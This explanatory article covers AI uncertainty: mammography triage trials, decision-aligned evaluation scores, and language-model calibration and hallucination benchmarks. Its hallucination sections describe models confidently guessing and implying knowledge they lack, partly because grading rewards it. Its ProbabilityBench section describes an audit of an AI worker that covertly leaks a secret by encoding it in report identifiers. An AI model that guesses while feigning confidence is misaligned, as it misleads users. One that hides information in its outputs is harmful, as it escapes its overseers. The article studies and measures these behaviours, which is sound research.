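By 2026, a prospective trial had tested a strategy in which AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to the abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer, the trial included 31,301 women who had mammograms between March 2022 and January 2024, and each exam also went through ordinary double reading. The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers,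 reduces workload*, reports that it also found 15% more cancers but raised recalls by nearly 15%.

This is stronger evidence than the retrospective studies provide, because radiologists actually read exams after the AI had sorted them. However, the AI sorted the exams by risk of cancer and didn't estimate uncertainty separately. The result supports clearing exams with a low enough probability of cancer, but it doesn't show that any of the uncertainty methods in the earlier benchmarks would improve on that probability.

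In a larger Swedish trial that used AI more cautiously, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary double reading or to a strategy in which AI sent low-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*). *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (Science Media Centre España, 2026) reports that the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, without more false positives. A radiologist still read every exam, so the trial doesn't test whether AI can safely decide alone.

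AI is also used in routine screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 12 German sites that used an AI system between July 2021 and February 2023. In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and any case that either finds suspicious goes to a conference. An overconfident AI does less damage there than in a system where nobody checks its confident decisions.

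### Whether standard scores favour the best decisions

A hospital that chooses a method from a benchmark assumes that a better score leads to better decisions. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*. They started with a decision, such as whether to treat a patient. If the harms are scaled so that an unnecessary treatment counts as $c$ and a missed disease as $1-c$, the best rule is to treat when the probability of disease is above $c$. For example, $c$ is 0.1 if a missed disease is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

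A benchmark can't know which $c$ its users will have. Schneider and colleagues call a score decision-aligned if it always ranks models by their average cost over some weighting $\pi(c)$ of the possible values:

$$\text{average cost} = \int_0^1 \text{cost}_c \, \pi(c) \, dc.$$

The Brier score weights all values of $c$ equally. Accuracy puts all the weight on $c = 0.5$, where both mistakes are equally bad. The log loss uses the weight $1/(c(1-c))$, which is largest where one kind of mistake does almost no harm and the decision is therefore easy.

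ECE, correctness AUROC and the area under the error-coverage curve do not correspond to any weighting, because the effect of one patient's prediction on these scores depends on the other patients' predictions, while the cost of treating that patient does not.

A score can fail this strict test and still be a useful guide, so the experiments matter more. Schneider and colleagues trained ten models on each of five tabular datasets for yes-or-no decisions, and did the same for predictions of a quantity, where a model could abstain at a fixed cost. They measured how closely each score's ranking of the models matched their ranking by the cost of the resulting decisions. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. Without ties, a value of 0.5 means 75% of model pairs are in the same order in both rankings. The averages here come from their results for each dataset.

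| Score | Treat or not, heart disease | Yes-or-no decisions, average | Abstaining on a quantity, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Brier score | 0.45 | 0.58 | not applicable |
| ECE | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Area under the error-coverage curve | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.20 | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| Prior-weighted utility | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Their own score, prior-weighted utility, uses a weighting in which missed cases usually count much more than false alarms, with most of the weight on values of $c$ around 0.1. It did best partly because they drew the values of $c$ in the experiment from the same weighting. When they drew them from quite different weightings, it was still among the best scores.

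In three case studies, which were a harder test, the new score did best on credit approval and second best on peer-to-peer lending. For a wind farm selling electricity, its agreement with actual profits was only 0.16 (−0.16 to 0.38 across resamples), so it was hardly reliable either.

For yes-or-no decisions, the standard proper scores were reasonable guides, and the new one improved on them moderately. The poor results for correctness AUROC are more troubling for the study of nineteen methods, because Mucsányi and colleagues used that score to choose each method's settings. But none of the datasets behind those poor results contain images, and the abstention results concern quantities such as fuel consumption, so it is still unknown whether AUROC is as poor a guide for referring scans. A hospital that knows its costs can avoid the problem by calculating the total cost of each method on its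 own held-out cases.

### Patient groups and the people who receive referrals

A referral threshold that is safe on average can be unsafe for some patients. Suppose a network assigns a 4% chance of error to every scan in a set and is wrong on exactly 4% of them. It is perfectly calibrated overall, even if its true error rate is 2% for four fifths of the patients and 12% for the rest. A system that refers only scans with more than a 5% predicted chance of error would accept all of these, although it should refer every patient in the smaller group.

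A certified bound on the overall error rate can hide a higher error rate in one group. If a system makes no errors on 300 accepted cases, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. If only 30 of those cases come from one group, the upper bound for that group is about 10%. A hospital that wants the 1% bound for every group needs about 300 accepted cases from each, with no errors.

The mammography studies found differences between groups of women. In the Dutch study, the AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so more of them would have had a radiologist read their exam. In the UK data, the diagnostic AI had much lower specificity than the human reader for women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women's exams without knowing their age and recovered much of the lost specificity, but it didn't outperform the reader. Referral can therefore reduce unequal performance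 when the AI's scores reflect it, but can't help a group for which the AI is confidently wrong. Schneider and colleagues warn that even an evaluation score that matches average costs well can favour a model that performs badly for a minority.

Referrals also take up doctors' time, and a better rule for when to refer can save a lot of it. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two systems that learn when to defer, one with uncertainty estimates and one without. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, both reached an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). The system with uncertainty estimates referred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the other.

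Savings in practice may be smaller than in such comparisons. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) used data from a chest X-ray aid already in service and estimated that routing cases by predicted disagreement would reduce clinicians' burden by 4.8%. The number of exams is also an imperfect measure of work, because those left for clinicians may be harder and take longer. According to RSNA's account of the Dutch study, further research, ideally a prospective trial, is needed on how much reading time the strategy would save. A change in the data can also sharply increase referrals. In the earlier example of shifted images, the share of declined cases rises from 34% to 72.5%, which few clinics could handle.

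Doctors may read referred cases differently, too. The retrospective mammography studies reuse decisions that radiologists made before any AI had selected the exams. In a live system, a radiologist would see mostly difficult cases and might know that the AI was unsure about them. This could make the radiologist more careful, or more inclined to recall healthy women. The 15% rise in recalls in the prospective trial is compatible with the second effect, but the radiologists also had AI support while reading, so the trial can't separate the effect of referral from the effect of that support.

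## Whether language models know when they are wrong

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so its softmax output always includes a probability for its answer. A chatbot can answer in any words, so it has no list of classes to spread the probability over. Most uncertainty methods score alike on image classifiers, but this is little evidence about language models, which need other measures of confidence and other tests.

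### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its confidence can be estimated from those probabilities, from the agreement among repeated answers, or from a confidence level included in the model's output.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to give the day and month of Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

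Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's successive tokens gives the model's confidence in that answer. Suppose the model gives "03" a probability of 0.10 and then "07" a probability of 0.15. Its confidence in 3 July is then 0.015. This works well here because the question fixes the format. In free text, "3 July" and "July 3rd" would split the probability of a single answer between them. Long answers would also score low whatever their content, since ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each multiply to 0.35.

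Measuring agreement among sampled answers avoids the problem of wording, provided that a judge (often another model) can tell which answers mean the same thing. The three birthday answers all differ, which is a strong sign of guessing. But a model can also repeat its mistakes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so at least one of these wrong answers appeared in half or more of the trials.

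The third option is to ask the model for a probability. The birthday question is a crude version of this, because it requested a date only if the model knew it. DeepSeek-V3 answered all three times, which implied that it knew the date, but its samples showed that it didn't.

### Calibration before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had language models evaluate their own answers. Kalai and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that a model's self-evaluations and its internal activations both help predict whether it is right.

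In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the model was well calibrated on four-option multiple-choice questions after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, which is part of the post-training that turns it into an assistant.

Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining should produce calibration. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, let $\hat{p}(A)$ be the model's total probability for them, and let $p(A)$ be their true share. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in $A$ by a factor $s$ and rescale, so that everything still sums to one. At $s = 1$, the log loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes at the rate

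$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds} = \hat{p}(A) - p(A).$$

If the model gives these texts too much total probability, shrinking $s$ lowers the loss, so training should already have made that change. At a minimum of the loss, the two totals match. This condition is weaker than a low ECE because it concerns only one threshold. The argument doesn't apply after post-training, which optimizes objectives other than log loss.

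A model that is calibrated in this sense can still produce many falsehoods. Suppose a model has learned nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates an equal probability. The model is calibrated because each date is right one time in 365, but a date sampled from this distribution is almost always wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derived a lower limit on the rate of such errors, and Kalai and colleagues extended it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

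A probability of 1/365 is still an excellent reason to decline.

 

Held-out data can also be used to correct badly calibrated token probabilities. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini's probabilities with those of an independent reference model. In one example, about whether a market was in a "bull", "bear" or "crisis" state, GPT-4.1-mini put almost all the probability on "bear", while the reference model gave "bull" the highest probability. Calibration reduced the divergence between the two models' probabilities from 0.521 to 0.022, where 0 means that they match. Temperature scaling could not have corrected that example, because it never changes which answer is most probable.

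### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-trained models still guess because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, answering has an expected score of $p$ and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better even at $p = 0.01$.

They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score of answering is then

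$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $t$. The logic is the same as in the cost rule for referring patients. The last column shows the expected score for a model with a 60% chance of being right.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

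(The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The effect on a leaderboard can be large. Two models might each be able to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One declines the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. The second model scores higher on accuracy, 64 to 60, but a penalty of one point per mistake lowers its score to 28 and leaves the first model's at 60.

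Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many subjects). The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer with errors in it. They therefore want the main benchmarks to include confidence targets, and doubt that adding a few specialized hallucination tests would change much.

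Explicit targets would also let evaluators measure the accuracy-coverage curve without requiring the model to state any probabilities. Running the same test at several values of $t$ would show how the model's accuracy changes as it declines more questions.

The calculation is hard to dispute, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker and doesn't measure how much of real models' guessing comes from grading. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and lists further causes, including fine-tuning that sharpens the model's probabilities and human feedback that rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. A stated target helps only if the model can estimate $p$. A model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer will give it even when the target is 0.9.

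### Guessing in the models of autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, has a benchmark that counts wrong answers separately from refusals. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}.$$

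The rate is the number of wrong answers a model gave as a share of all the questions it failed to answer correctly. It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

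These rates are spread far too widely to count as clustering. They have also changed quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025 (*Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*), and the rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 points lower (The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). At OpenAI, the rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 1.1 of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, so comparisons across versions are inexact. But questions that nearly every model gets right barely count toward this rate, so the change should affect it less than it affects accuracy.

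Published hallucination rates can measure different things. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post first listed GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later the same day. Both are so far below 51% that OpenAI must have used different questions or a different definition.

The hallucination rate measures how readily a model abstains, not how well calibrated it is. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 60% chance on each of another 50, and its stated confidence matches these chances exactly. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate depends entirely on which questions it answers.

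| Rule | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | 100% | 50 |
| Answer only above 75% confidence | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% | 40 |

The last column is the benchmark's net score, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. The model with a rate of 100% does better on that score. A very weak model can also have a low rate because it declines nearly every question. Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, with the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the leaderboard.

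The net score and the rate together give a rough estimate of how often each model was right and wrong. For Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy on the October leaderboard, the numbers of wrong and declined answers can be estimated from the published accuracy and net score. The figures are approximate, are given per 100 questions, and count partial answers as declined.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
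|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, but someone who can't check them might well prefer Gemini 4 Carbon. Each row is only one point on a model's accuracy-coverage curve. To match Carbon, Fable would have to withdraw about 27 of its 90 answers, and at least 17 of those would have to be wrong. Choosing them by confidence would depend on how well Fable ranks its right answers above its wrong ones, which AA-Omniscience doesn't test. The two sizes of Gemma 3 that Rabanser and Papernot compared ranked their multiple-choice answers about equally well, so language models could differ widely in how much they guess and still be similar at ranking.

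The falling rates also support Kalai and colleagues' view that guessing is not inevitable. But Google reduced guessing drastically while tests such as HLE-Diamond, a revised Humanity's Last Exam, were still scored by correct answers alone in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This suggests that developers need not wait for every benchmark to change its grading.

The same index now penalizes guessing in one place, AA-Omniscience, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination has a weight of 5%. Under these weights, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and declines the rest would gain from one more guess only if its chance of being right were above about 56%. This gives developers who want to rank highly some reason to train models to decline, though the effect on behaviour is unproven.

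### A benchmark with known probabilities

Real questions have answers, but the right probability to assign to each answer is unknown. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by inventing small worlds in which they can calculate the right probability for every case.

Each world has hidden factors $Z$ with known probabilities, a fixed rule $g$ that determines the outcome, and a second rule $\phi$ that determines which facts are visible. The probability of a positive outcome, given visible facts $x$, is

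$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{z:\, g(z)=1,\ \phi(z)=x} P(z)}{\sum_{z:\, \phi(z)=x} P(z)}.$$

The denominator sums over every hidden state that would produce the same visible facts, and the numerator sums over only those with a positive outcome. Fixed templates then turn the facts into a short memo. The memo keeps every visible fact and adds no other information about the outcome, so the probability remains exact for the text.

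One of the three worlds is an audit of an AI worker that may be leaking a secret letter. The worker files reports under a random 16-letter identifier, and half the time it writes the secret letter into the identifier, at a position that depends on the type of report. In one memo, the secret letter is somewhere from a to h, and the letter at the relevant position is h. If the worker leaked the secret, the letter there was certain to fall in that range. If it didn't, the letter had an 8 in 26 chance of doing so. The probability of a leak is therefore

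$$\frac{1}{1 + 8/26} \approx 0.765.$$

The memo omits the positions, so a model has to work them out from other memos with known outcomes. The other two worlds concern whether a journal or conference accepts a paper and whether a company defaults on its debts. In both, eight factors and a random adjustment determine the outcome, and the memos also contain irrelevant details such as the number of authors or employees. Dai and colleagues made each world harder by hiding more of the relevant facts.

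The study covered sixteen models, each given 25 example memos and 900 test cases per world. Eight were ordinary generative models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The other eight were "decision models", such as Jev and Perplexity Decider, which return a probability instead of writing text. The score was the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probability (the avoidable part of the log loss), so zero is the best value.

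GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two worlds. More expensive models did not reliably give more accurate probabilities. Decision models were usually the better value, accounting for ten of the fourteen cases in which no other model was both cheaper and more accurate.

A closer comparison of two models varied the number of examples. The table shows the results for peer review. The first row, calculated from the published properties of that world, is for a forecaster who always states the overall acceptance rate of 24%.

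| Forecast | Divergence from the true probabilities |
|---|---|
| Always 24% | 0.36 |
| Jev, no examples | 0.248 |
| Jev, 50 examples | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no examples | 0.199 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 50 examples | 0.411 |

With 50 examples, GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than a forecaster who ignores the memo. That forecaster would still have a perfect ECE, like the one who always states the long-run frequency of rain. More examples helped both models on credit risk, so they did harm only in certain worlds.

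Neither model scored close to zero, but zero may be impossible to achieve. Fifty examples cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations of factors, and even an ideal learner could not recover the exact rule from them. The distance to zero therefore overstates the room for improvement, just as the distance to a perfect ordering of its mistakes does for an image classifier.

The rule in the leak audit is simple enough for a model to find. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Luna was given 50 memos that showed the exact secret letter, and it wrote a program that matched the best possible decision on all 500 test cases. But the program returned a probability of 1 whenever the letters matched, when the true probability was 26/27, or about 0.963.

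Dai and colleagues also used the known answers to check the tools researchers use on real data. Standard estimates of the lowest achievable error rate were often too high, even with 4,000 cases. On a real benchmark, such an estimate would make models look closer to the best achievable performance than they are. An estimate of calibration error across subgroups was above zero even for the true probabilities, as ECE is with limited data.

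ProbabilityBench covers three artificial domains with memos written from templates, and it doesn't include the largest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. It also tests how well models estimate the probability of outside events, so a model could estimate the risk of default well and still be unable to tell that a birthday it has just given is wrong.
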